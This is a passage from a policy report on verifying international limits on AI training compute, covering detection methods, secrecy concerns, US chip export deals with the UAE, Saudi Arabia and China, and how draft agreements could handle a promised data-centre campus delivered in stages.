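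In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could probably design and test one version of an on-chip method in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. In November 2026 Kimpson and colleagues wrote that on-chip methods need tamper-resistant readouts and trustworthy monitoring software, which did not yet exist.

### The secrecy objection

An instrument that can detect training may also reveal what the owner has good reason to hide. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used physical signals to recover a model's structure and weights, and to reconstruct users' text. A company could lose its most valuable product this way, and a government that uses the same data centre for intelligence work could reject the agreement because of the risk.

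One way to limit what monitoring reveals is to collect less data. Gargiulo and Kulp found that cutting their sampling rate 256-fold made little difference to accuracy, and the simulated site meter needed only two readings a second. A slow meter that measures thousands of chips together probably reveals little about any one model.

Re-running is harder to reconcile with secrecy, because someone has to handle the model and the users' requests. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests neutral data centres that the parties would jointly build and guard. It also mentions confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that can run code approved by both sides without showing either side the other's data. The board doubts that this would be secure against every state. Monfared and colleagues support that doubt, noting that researchers have already broken such protection cheaply and that Nvidia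 excludes advanced physical attacks from its security promises.

These replies seem adequate for a campus used to read X-rays and translate documents, but they are less convincing for military work. The parties could exempt secret military sites, but they would have to count the chips there as possible training capacity, because no outsider could check them.

### Two designs for a complete system

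Baker and colleagues propose combining six layers of verification: security features inside chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They argue that each layer could verify an agreement on its own if fully developed, so a cheater would have to defeat them all.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, rely more on a shared facility. Their scheme would install simple, single-purpose verification hardware in ordinary data centres. The sensitive calculations would run in a mutually verified data centre, which both sides had checked thoroughly enough to trust with their secrets. They designed the scheme for difficult conditions, in which distributed training is efficient, algorithms improve quickly and governments use AI for secret work.

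Both designs need small clusters that the two parties trust. Baker and colleagues' design uses them to analyse what the network devices and sensors record. If the parties could not agree on how to build and guard these clusters, several of the six layers would be weakened at once, so the layers are less independent than they look.

Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues say readiness depends on progress on a list of research problems. Until there is enough progress, they expect cheaters could get around the technical layers of verification, so inspectors would have to rely mainly on the layers that depend on people.

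In the example, a campus that takes three years to build and starts now would open in late 2029, before the five years of effort were complete. Even if that effort had begun when Harack and colleagues published their report in 2025, it would last until 2030.

### Fitting the equipment during construction

Nobody has yet had a chance to tamper with the campus, which gives it one advantage over the frozen data centres. During construction, inspectors can trace the cables before walls and floors cover them, and confirm that every power line passes through a meter. They can also take apart a random sample of chips. Builders can design the racks and cooling around secure enclosures. Inspectors can record the permitted work before the operator takes control of the chips, which would address the main weakness of Kimpson's detector.

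The owner of an old data centre has had years to alter its wiring and chips. Meters and network devices can still be added, and Baker and colleagues think devices outside the chip may be the best way to make existing hardware verifiable. But the strongest versions of their network devices need redesigned hardware next to the chips. It would make sense to cut the power at the old sites and concentrate the more complicated verification equipment at the new one.

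Early installation does less to reassure the state that receives the campus. If its rival supplies both the chips and the monitoring equipment, the receiving state has reason to fear hidden access. The UN board wants several countries to audit the hardware and software. The two sides could choose parts at random, install some and let the receiving state dismantle the rest. Early installation also becomes less useful over time, because every repair and every new generation of chips is another opportunity to change the equipment.

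### What laboratory tests leave open

The cheats in these experiments were researchers with a few chips. A state could build its own copy of the detector and practise for months until its disguise worked. Rahman and Tajdari came closest to testing this. In their last round, the cheat knew how the previous classifier worked, and the best disguises escaped it up to 94 per cent of the time. After retraining on those disguises, the classifier caught them all. A state would not hand over its disguise for retraining, so the range of 43 to 87 per cent for similar but unfamiliar disguises is a better guide.

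Kimpson's disguises did not adapt to the detector, and they involved a model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Kimpson and colleagues also had to choose many of the characteristics of inference themselves when they simulated a whole site. Rahman and Tajdari, Gargiulo and Kulp, and Kimpson all measured Nvidia chips, but a campus might use another company's chips.

A large training run has to stay hidden for a long time. If a detector had even a 10 per cent chance of catching it on any day, and the days were independent, it would have a more than 99.9 per cent chance of catching it within 72 days. The days would probably not be independent, because a disguise that works one day will usually work the next. Inspectors would therefore do better to change their methods from time to time than to watch longer with the same one.

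A state can also obstruct inspectors without disguising anything, as North Korea did when it refused to allow instruments in its waste tanks. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could make such a refusal itself a violation. They also want companies and intelligence agencies to attack prototypes before anyone relies on them. These attacks would be a much harder test than any so far, though an agency that found a weakness might prefer to keep it secret and use it later.

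## What conditional chip and data-centre deals show

No state is known to have received a data centre in return for limiting its AI training. The closest practical evidence comes from American deals that promise or permit AI chips on other conditions, mostly about who may own or use them. These deals serve trade and export control, but they show what can happen to a promise of computing capacity between announcement and delivery.

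### The campus in Abu Dhabi

On 15 May 2025, President Trump and the president of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Emirati company G42 would build the campus and operate it with several American companies, starting with 1 gigawatt. The plan reserved the computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. The UAE promised to prevent anyone from diverting the technology and to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure. The two governments would also tighten checks on customers' identities.

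The chips needed separate approval, which Washington gave in November 2025 on condition that the UAE provided security assurances and set up a "Regulated Technology Environment", according to Khaleej Times' *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official* (2026). The Commerce Department announced that G42 could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. In January 2026, G42's chief executive expected the first chips within two months, according to Il Denaro's *Tecnologia, per il campus di Abu Dhabi arrivano i chip di IA*. They arrived in May, and the Emirati ambassador announced the delivery without saying how many chips came, according to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026).

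The published sizes are enough to work out what each stage could do if someone misused it. In *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*, written for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) put one of Nvidia's GB200 chips at about 2.5 H100s. The table assumes that G42's chips are similar, that a megawatt supports about 1,000 H100-equivalents, and that utilisation is 40 per cent.

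| Stage | H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| G42's 2025 licence | 87,500 | 330 days |
| First 200 megawatts | 200,000 | 145 days |
| First gigawatt | 1 million | 29 days |
| Full 5 gigawatts | 5 million | 6 days |

If other governments needed 90 days to respond, they could stop a forbidden training run on the first 200 megawatts but not on the first gigawatt. Above about 320 megawatts, or less with newer chips, they could not respond in time. Under a staged limit on training, the first delivery would therefore be fairly safe, and the important decision would be whether to allow the second.

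In July 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, began allowing recipients on an approved list to import chips without a licence, as long as all the end users are also on the list. G42 had previously needed a licence. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* lists the approved recipients as Emirati government agencies, eight American companies, and G42 and its cloud business, Core42. Approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027. To stay approved after that, they must become "U.S. companies" or apply again.

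That expiry date gives Washington a regular occasion to check whether the UAE has kept its promises. But approval depends on who receives the chips, and the published terms don't limit how many they can receive. If G42 can import chips without a licence, the 35,000-chip cap in its old licence no longer limits its imports.

Construction has gone quickly, according to the builder, Khazna. One of its executives told Khaleej Times that workers had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings within about a year, and that customers would get capacity in 2026 (*Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict*, 2026). In late October, however, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) described progress on the first 200 megawatts as unclear and everything beyond the first phase as still only planned.

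The rest may look quite different from the announcement. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and a month later Iran's armed forces named the new campus as a target. The UAE is now planning a network of smaller sites across the country, some underground, according to a Reuters report summarised in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026). Reuters relied on six unnamed people and could not establish whether anyone had approved the plan, or how it would affect cost and schedule.

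The UAE has an obvious military reason to spread the sites out, but doing so would also make them harder to track by satellite. If a staged agreement had promised "a campus", the parties would now have to argue about whether the new network counted as the same facility.

Saudi Arabia's deal was smaller at first and vaguer in its terms. In the first phase, Humain, a new state-backed company, could buy 18,000 of Nvidia's latest chips, or about 45,000 H100-equivalents on the same assumption. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought this was enough for serious commercial work but no threat to the American lead. Company announcements at the time suggested sales of hundreds of thousands of chips over five years, and in November 2025 the Commerce Department let Humain buy as many chips as G42. The two analysts thought that a Gulf country's companies would be on course for frontier-scale data centres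 if they acquired more than about 400,000 H100-equivalents within two years. The promised campus in the running example is that size.

### H200 chips for China

The sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China is a closer parallel to a compute agreement, because the two governments are rivals. Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200, which is about as fast as the H100 but has more memory, to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the main conditions:

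- Sellers could ship to China and Macau at most half as many chips as they shipped to American customers for use at home.
- Exports could not reduce the production capacity available to American customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips' performance and security.
- Chinese buyers had to follow compliance procedures, including screening.
- Chips that entered the United States on their way to China would incur a 25 per cent tariff.

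By mid-May, Washington had approved about ten Chinese firms to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but none had received any. Tech Times reported that the firms had paused their orders after guidance from Beijing, which wanted them to buy domestic chips. Routing the chips through the United States allowed Washington to test them, but it also made the Chinese government suspect that someone might tamper with them there. A state that received a whole campus from its rival would have the same worry on a larger scale.

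Li (2026) reports in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that more buyers had US licences by July, but deliveries were still negligible. ByteDance and Tencent finally received some H200s in August. China was issuing its own import licences case by case, and James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's allowance, by then thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. In practice that meant Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

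By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth of them there in the previous quarter. She did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

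The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong could reach 10^27 FLOP in about 48 days if somebody could power and connect them all. Whether they count toward China's total depends on the rule. Counting chips when they leave the United States would add all of them, while counting chips when someone switches them on would add none. Nvidia's revenue isn't a reliable measure of installed chips either, since a company can record a sale long before anyone installs the chip.

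It is also hard to say who failed to deliver. The United States allowed the sales, China let in only a few of the chips, and a private company then stopped shipping. If the chips had been China's reward for freezing its training, China could have complained that it had not received them, and the United States could have replied that China had kept them out. North Korea's reactors were late because the suppliers were slow, but a promise can evidently also fail because the recipient has lost interest.

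### Renting chips in other countries

Chinese companies could also use American chips by renting them abroad. As the United States tightened its controls, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips. An October 2023 rule barred exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not expressly mention renting (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its rules (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

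The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that the centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. BIS will consider applications case by case. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that report on the chips.

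The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 16,000, and the threshold equals about 750 H100s. The chip is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so its score is about the same at either precision. Reporting only the 16-bit speed would therefore not make the chip look slower than it is.

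At 40 per cent utilisation, 750 H100s would need more than a century to reach 10^27 FLOP, a little over a year to reach 10^25, and 39 days to reach 10^24, the ceiling that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose.

Some of the clauses deal with problems that a limit on training would also face. Splitting the chips among several sites does not avoid the threshold, because BIS counts "linked data centers" together. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes these as sites whose connections let them operate as a single pooled resource. This seems to cover the distributed training methods that Google and others have tested, as long as someone detects the connection.

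The rule also applies to chips already in place. If a data centre later starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold, its owner, its operator or whoever makes the transfer needs a licence. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days to get one or face restrictions on future exports. The penalty applies to future shipments presumably because the US government cannot easily take back chips from another country.

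If a data centre will not provide information about its customer checks, the law presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Baker and colleagues similarly suggest treating a refusal to cooperate as a violation.

The weakest part for verification is an exemption for chips used only in commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or videos to users. The evidence that the chips do nothing else is an online report. That may be enough for a trade rule, but a state that had agreed to limit training would be unlikely to accept its rival's word that a data centre full of training-capable chips was running only recommender systems.

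### When policy changes

The new rule has upset businesses partly because BIS says the 2023 rule already covered chips abroad if a Chinese company was the exclusive or main remote user. BIS advises companies that read the 2023 rule more narrowly to report their own violations. A firm that built a data centre in Malaysia and relied on BIS's published advice could therefore now be accused of having broken the rule from the start.

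Foreign governments also have to guess which part of the American government will prevail. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, but its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale takes this as evidence of a split over whether to issue the rule. China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures, and The Straits Times notes that the trade truce between the two countries has to be extended by 10 January. A dispute over chips could therefore spread to Chinese exports of critical minerals.

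Four days after BIS released the rule, Trump went further, saying that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad and would impose an enormous tax on any that did, according to the Hungarian news site Infostart. He had unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus only eighteen months earlier. His remark did not create a rule, and a ban might not apply to the campus, because G42 is building it. But American companies are supposed to help run it, so anyone planning the second phase has to take the remark into account.

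Since January 2025, the United States has adopted a worldwide chip rule and abandoned it without ever enforcing it. It has also promised the Gulf states large data centres, opened chip sales to China, eased controls on the UAE and tightened them on rented chips. The campus in the running example would take three years to build, so a state that froze its own data centres in return would be relying on American policy to remain stable for longer than it recently has.

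| | What was on offer | What the recipient had to wait for | Who checked | After policy changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 5-gigawatt campus, with chips in batches | Security assurances and American approval | The two governments jointly | Easier imports from July 2026; uncertainty since Trump's remarks |
| Saudi Arabia | 18,000 chips first, perhaps hundreds of thousands later | American approval, given in November 2025 | Unclear from the May 2025 announcements | The November rule covers any site serving Chinese firms |
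| H200 sales | Up to 75,000 or 100,000 chips for each approved firm | An American licence and test, then a Chinese import licence | A laboratory in the United States; the buyers' own screening | Most chips stuck in Hong Kong; Nvidia stopped shipping |
| Rented chips | No promise, but BIS had advised that renting was allowed | Nothing, until November 2026 | The data centres themselves | Operators need a licence within 90 days |

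The checks in all four cases mostly cover who has the chips or pays for them. Even with American operators, it would remain unclear what the chips are used for, because these operators have limited visibility into what their customers do, as Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy point out. Governments are therefore gaining practice in tracking chips and vetting customers, but learning very little about how to tell whether a data centre is training a model.

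### Arguments for and against

Supporters argue that chip deals give Washington leverage, because a country that builds its AI industry on American chips has a reason to protect them and stay on good terms with the supplier. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy accept this for well-designed deals, and see some benefit even in keeping Chinese customers dependent on foreign cloud services. As Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang argued that shutting American companies out of China would help their Chinese competitors.

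A promised facility can reassure a state that wants a long-term tie to the United States. On Lawrence's account, North Korea asked for reactors because they would create such a tie for decades. The argument also fits the UAE, whose ambassador says that it is not hedging, and G42 may have to become an American company to keep its access. But it fits China badly. Beijing kept out most of the H200s because it did not want its companies to depend on American chips, and in 2026 it seems to regard such a tie as a reason to refuse a promised facility.

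The main objection is that the chips strengthen whoever receives them. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Tech Times, argued that every chip sold to China means fewer for American firms and a smaller American lead. The January conditions were supposed to keep the sales from reducing American firms' supply. The sales have probably had little effect on the American lead so far, because only tens of thousands of chips are reported to have got through, but the effect would be much larger if Beijing released the 600,000 in Hong Kong.

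Critics of the Gulf deals worry more about control, because too large a deal could move frontier AI development abroad, to governments whose interests only partly match America's. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy suggest dividing the chips among several companies, because a state would find it awkward to nationalise and combine the companies' data centres. This is a reasonable commercial safeguard, but it would do less to support a limit on training, since a state can split a training run between distant sites with little loss of speed.

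### What outsiders cannot know

The public does not know how many chips have reached the UAE or exactly what G42 promised in return. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy expected many specifics of the Gulf deals to stay undisclosed. It is also unclear how other Emirati companies can join the approved list, a process that National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* calls "undefined".

The secrecy makes it hard to tell whether the conditions work. G42's first chips arrived about two months later than its chief executive had expected. Washington may have held them back until the UAE met a security condition, which would mean the staging worked. But the war in the Gulf or an ordinary shipping delay would explain the late arrival equally well. If nobody has reported a diverted chip, the safeguards may be working or may have missed a diversion. To tell which, an outsider would need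 to compare the number of chips shipped with the number in the racks, and neither government has published those figures.

The Chinese case is also hard to interpret because Nvidia has not said why it stopped shipping. The case shows that recipients may not want what they were promised if Beijing refused to admit the chips, or that suppliers may be unreliable if Nvidia stopped because of political pressure in the United States. Negotiators would use quite different clauses to guard against these two failures.

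## Rules for facilities that have been promised but not built

Researchers have published four fairly detailed drafts of an agreement to limit AI training, but none seems to have a clause on a data centre that one party has promised another. The 15 articles by Scher and colleagues don't include one. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the policies in all four drafts into categories, none of which is for promised data centres.

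### The limits in the four drafts

Scher and colleagues propose that a coalition led by the United States and China ban large training runs and much of the research that makes training more efficient. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues (2025), is a plan to prevent human extinction from AI for at least 20 years. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) wants governments to block AI that is general, autonomous and smarter than people, and to encourage more limited tools instead. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) collect the tools governments would need for a "Compute Pause Button".

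The last column of the table shows how long the 400,000-H100-equivalent campus in the running example would take to reach each ceiling, at 40 per cent utilisation.

| Draft | Ceiling on a training run | Oversight starts at | Limit on speed | Campus reaches the ceiling in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for further training of older models | 10^22 FLOP | None, but anything above 16 H100-equivalents must be in a declared facility | Under 2 hours |
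| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP, as an example | Not set | 10^20 FLOP/s, as an example | 17 hours |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s, with licences from 10^17 | 72 days |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s, with reporting from 10^18 | 72 days |

The figures for Miotti and colleagues come from Koopmanschap and Barten, who also list 10^25 FLOP as a strict limit in the paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues. That paper mentions 10^25 FLOP only as a figure that regulators often cite.

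Miotti's speed limit of 10^19 FLOP/s is about 10,000 H100-equivalents, so if it applies to a whole site, it rules out a campus 40 times that size. Aguirre's chapter *How to not build AGI* applies its limit of 10^20 FLOP/s to the output of a single AI system, so the campus could comply by running several systems side by side.

Under the lowest ceiling, breakout time offers almost no protection. If other governments needed 30 days to respond, the largest safe stock would be fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues accept this. They estimate that scrapping the world's AI chips and the factories that make them might lengthen breakout time to a decade or more, but they would rather keep the chips for their benefits and rely on inspectors. If inspectors cannot tell what a facility is doing, its owner has to switch it off.

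### New chips, new sites and changing limits

Scher and colleagues propose the most complete rules on new capacity. Inspectors would track every new AI chip. A government would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any of these chips and wait for approval, which it would normally get if the chips stayed within the coalition. Sales of chip-making machines would need the unanimous consent of the coalition's council, because a factory can add to a country's capacity for many years, while a chip is useful for only a few.

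The closest thing in the draft to a replacement clause is a power to cap annual chip production. The cap would allow "replacement of aging chips and modest expansion for approved applications". The draft does not define "modest", but a campus four times the size of the frozen stock would be hard to describe that way. Al Ramiah and colleagues also suggest production quotas, partly modelled on those the US government sets for controlled drugs.

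Three of the drafts have procedures for changing the limits. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel adjust the limit when a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than before. Under Aguirre's *Appendixes*, an international agency could lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if that became safe.

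MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why nobody can choose the right ceiling on training compute years ahead. The formulas that relate compute to a model's performance assume fixed algorithms and data, and both are improving quickly. The parties will therefore probably revise the ceiling between promising the campus and opening it. A lower ceiling makes each undelivered chip more dangerous, so the agreement needs to state whether a revision also reduces the delivery and, if so, what the recipient gets in exchange. The drafts do not specify this because they do not cover promised deliveries.

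### When a promised chip starts to count

The strictest rule would count the whole campus from its announcement. The 1972 missile agreement treated unfinished launchers similarly. The recipient would have to make room under its limit immediately, so its total could not jump when the campus opened. But a campus can be announced long before it is built. The one in Abu Dhabi would have counted as about 5 million H100-equivalents in May 2025, a year before its first chips arrived. A recipient could lose real capacity in exchange for a campus that had only been announced, and a slow supplier could prolong that loss.

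Counting chips only when someone switches them on is fairer to the recipient, because idle chips would not use up its limit. It is also the easiest rule to exploit. A state could fill a warehouse or even a finished building with chips while staying within its limit, and then switch them all on.

Counting on arrival avoids both problems, as long as the parties agree on whether chips stranded somewhere like Hong Kong have arrived.

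A tidier arrangement could build on the tracking rules of Scher and colleagues, though they do not propose it themselves. Each chip could be on the supplier's account from the factory until handover at a named place, and on the recipient's account afterwards, whether or not it has power. Planned buildings could go on a separate register, so that everyone knows about them but they do not use up the limit. Chips would leave the account only when inspectors certified their destruction. Scher and colleagues already apply this last rule, including to broken and surplus chips, so that nobody can write off a chip and later repair it.

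### Adding to the limit or retiring old chips

If the recipient has to retire old chips with the same combined speed as the new ones it adds, its total stays at 100,000 H100-equivalents and its breakout time stays at 289 days. The swap has to be measured by speed because about 40,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips match 100,000 H100s, so replacing every chip one for one would multiply the recipient's total speed by 2.5.

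This rule protects the freeze well but gives the recipient very little. The recipient would give up training and get newer chips with the same total speed as its old ones. A state might accept that if its rival took on the same limit, but not in exchange for a one-sided freeze.

Adding the campus to the frozen stock makes the promise much more attractive but cuts the breakout time to 58 days. A compromise would be to deliver the full campus and retire all the old chips. This would lengthen the breakout time by only two weeks; the larger benefit is that inspectors would have one site to watch, with monitoring equipment built in.

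The order of the swap will cause trouble because the recipient won't want to destroy its old chips until the new ones work, and the supplier won't want both sets running. The 1922 naval treaty handled a similar overlap by setting a deadline for disabling the old ship, even if the new one was late. The recipient could send its old chips in batches to a sealed store abroad, where inspectors could destroy each batch once its replacements were running.

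### Holding back the chips

A data centre without chips cannot train anything. At Epoch AI's prices, a 400-megawatt campus costs about $15 billion, including about $10 billion for servers and networking. A supplier that withheld the chips until inspections were complete would hold back about two-thirds of the value. The deal with North Korea used the same idea for the reactors' key components.

That deal also shows the drawback, because its schedule allowed months for inspections that needed years. A supplier that has changed its mind can also use unfinished inspections as an excuse never to deliver.

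Inspectors could check AI chips well before a promised facility is finished. Scher and colleagues give governments 120 days to find every group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents and move it into a declared facility. Another timetable in their draft has inspectors register clusters of 10,000 on the first day, 1,000 by day 10 and 100 by day 100, but leaves clusters of 16 until the second year. Scher and colleagues are guessing at these times, and nobody has tried to meet them. But even the slower timetable would end before a three-year construction project, so there is no good reason to delay the inventory until the chips are ready to ship.

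Two additions would help, both inferred from the Korean case. The recipient should have to preserve purchase records, electricity bills and server logs from the day it signs, because the Agreed Framework had no explicit clause requiring this and the evidence decayed. The inspectors should also have a deadline for raising specific objections, and the supplier should have to ship if they raise none by then. The countdown would pause whenever the recipient refused access, since otherwise the recipient could block inspectors until the deadline passed.

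### Licences and foreign control

The supplier can also deliver chips that need a licence to keep working. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe offline licensing, in which each chip counts its own operations and shuts down or slows severely once it has used up its allowance. The owner then needs a new licence, which can arrive on a physical device if the site has no internet connection. They cite an estimate that engineers could add this to existing chips within a year through firmware, the software built into the hardware. Intel already sells processors with features that it can activate this way. But a well-resourced state might alter the firmware or forge licences, and more secure versions would take longer to develop.

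Licences that grant an allowance of operations have an advantage over slow links between chips, because the allowance applies however the developer divides the training run. Al Ramiah and colleagues doubt the long-term value of limiting links, because developers keep finding ways to train with less communication.

Licensing does not separate training from inference. A busy campus of 400,000 H100-equivalents performs about 10^26 operations a week, so a weekly licence large enough to serve its customers would also cover about a tenth of a 10^27 FLOP run. Licences are mainly useful for responding quickly. Once inspectors suspected a forbidden run, the issuer could end it within a week by refusing to renew the licence, without sending anyone to the site.

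The issuer could also refuse for reasons unrelated to training. Outside their main text, Scher and colleagues mention several ways to share or move the issuer's power. American and Chinese officials could install shutdown switches in each other's data centres. Each licence could require approval from several governments. Or the parties could put important facilities in third countries, which could seize them if one side withdrew.

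Switches on both sides are the most even-handed of these options, because each government would know that the other could retaliate. But a hacker or a false alarm could shut down AI services used by hospitals and companies in both countries. Third countries also have risks. In March 2026, for example, Iran attacked Amazon's data centres in the UAE.

### If either side defaults

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state suspected of cheating has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The council can then order more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or, at the extreme, recommend sabotage or military action. But the council decides by consensus and its first members are the United States and China, so either could apparently block a ruling against itself. A state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and remove or disable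 its chips under supervision before leaving.

The draft, like the Agreed Framework, has no specific remedy for a recipient whose supplier does not deliver. This gap is serious in a staged limit because the recipient has already frozen its data centres by the time the supplier is late.

An agreement could give the recipient a less dangerous fallback than resuming training if the promised facility is late. The supplier could deposit money with a third party and forfeit part of it at each missed deadline. It could also provide inference from its own data centres, much as North Korea received fuel oil while it waited for its reactors. Or the recipient could run inference on some of its frozen chips while inspectors watch. Letting the recipient resume training would undo the freeze, so it should be a last resort, if it is allowed at all.

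With automatic penalties, a recipient might cause a delay in order to collect. It can also be unclear who caused a delay, as with the H200 sales to China. A narrow definition of delivery would settle most such disputes. The supplier would have delivered once it had presented the agreed chips, with their export licences, at a named border crossing, even if the recipient turned them away. If the supplier's government or companies held the chips back, the supplier would be in default whatever the reason. The parties could suspend the delivery dates for a war, but they should list in advance what else qualifies.

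### Outputs that nobody can take back

Most of these remedies deal with hardware, which a government can withhold, switch off or ship home. A data centre's outputs are easier to move. The weights of a model with 72 billion parameters fit on a memory stick, whereas used reactor fuel is heavy and dangerous to transport.

Scher and colleagues face this problem with models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download the weights of many of them. The draft limits further training of these models to 10^23 FLOP, so that nobody can improve them much, but does not try to recall them. Aguirre argues more generally that governments should decide before a system exists, because a developer that has paid for one will be under enormous pressure to use it, and others will be tempted to steal it.

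The most direct way to control trained weights is to require approval before training. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to submit its code, data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the technical body could pause it if the model showed worrying abilities.

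Al Ramiah and colleagues add a technical safeguard called model locking, in which chips encrypt the weights during training and only chips with the right key can run the finished model. If several governments each held part of the key, none could release the model alone. They cite an estimate that this would take one to five years to develop. Model locking would make stolen weights useless, but it would not stop the original developer from misusing the model internally, and on the promised campus that developer might be the state that others are worried about.

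Generated training data is harder to control, because producing it looks like ordinary inference. Aguirre's accounting rules deal with part of the problem by including the compute used to produce a model's training data in that model's total. In reinforcement learning, the total would therefore include the compute used to generate attempts as well as the compute used to update the weights. If a small model were trained on a large model's answers, the large model's compute would also be added to the small model's total.

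It is hard to know where text came from. Much of the web now contains AI-written passages, and a literal reading would count the compute behind all the systems that wrote them toward every new model's total. Aguirre stops counting where a person has made a "significant change", which is sensible but open to dispute. He also leaves out trial models that people discard, so a developer could train a hundred and report only the best. Bulk use would be easier to check at the campus. Al Ramiah and colleagues want cloud companies to verify the identity and purpose of their largest customers, and the campus could apply the same rule to anyone who collects billions of answers.

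Research results may be impossible to control once a capable model is working on them. Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. They were not very worried in August 2025, because models did not seem able to speed up AI research much. Models have improved a great deal since, so negotiators could not rely on that judgement now. It would be more practical for the parties to restrict which models the campus may run at all. They could agree on a list before it opens and require consent for additions, although the recipient's companies would then always be somewhat behind their competitors.

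### A four-step schedule for the example campus

The schedule below illustrates how these choices could fit together and does not come from any of the drafts. The supplier promises 400,000 H100-equivalents within three years, the recipient freezes 100,000, and the agreement forbids runs of 10^27 FLOP or more. The breakout times assume 40 per cent utilisation, no preparation time and no hidden chips. The figures in brackets show how long the recipient would need to match a 10^27 FLOP run that uses today's algorithms if algorithms improved threefold every year, the slowest of the estimates Barnett cites.

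| Step | Delivered | Verified before delivery | Breakout time after the step | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Signing | Construction starts; the supplier provides inference from its own data centres | Frozen chips counted and without power | 289 days (289) | If the chips restart, construction and the service stop. If construction is late, the recipient gets money from the deposit |
| 2. Year 2 | Finished buildings and 40,000 H100-equivalents | National inventory of chips; cables, meters and licensing system at the campus | 207 days (23) | If the recipient cheats, its licences lapse. If chips are late, it may run inference on an equal amount of frozen capacity |
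| 3. Year 2½ | Another 160,000, in batches | Each batch of old chips sealed in a store abroad; every earlier delivery matched to a rack | 145 days (9) | If a chip is missing, deliveries stop until inspectors find it. If chips are late, old ones stay in the store undestroyed |
| 4. Year 3 | The last 200,000 | Old chips destroyed; a successful exercise in detecting and stopping a test run within 30 days | 72 days (3) | If the recipient cheats, its licences lapse. If chips are late, it gets the rest of the deposit |

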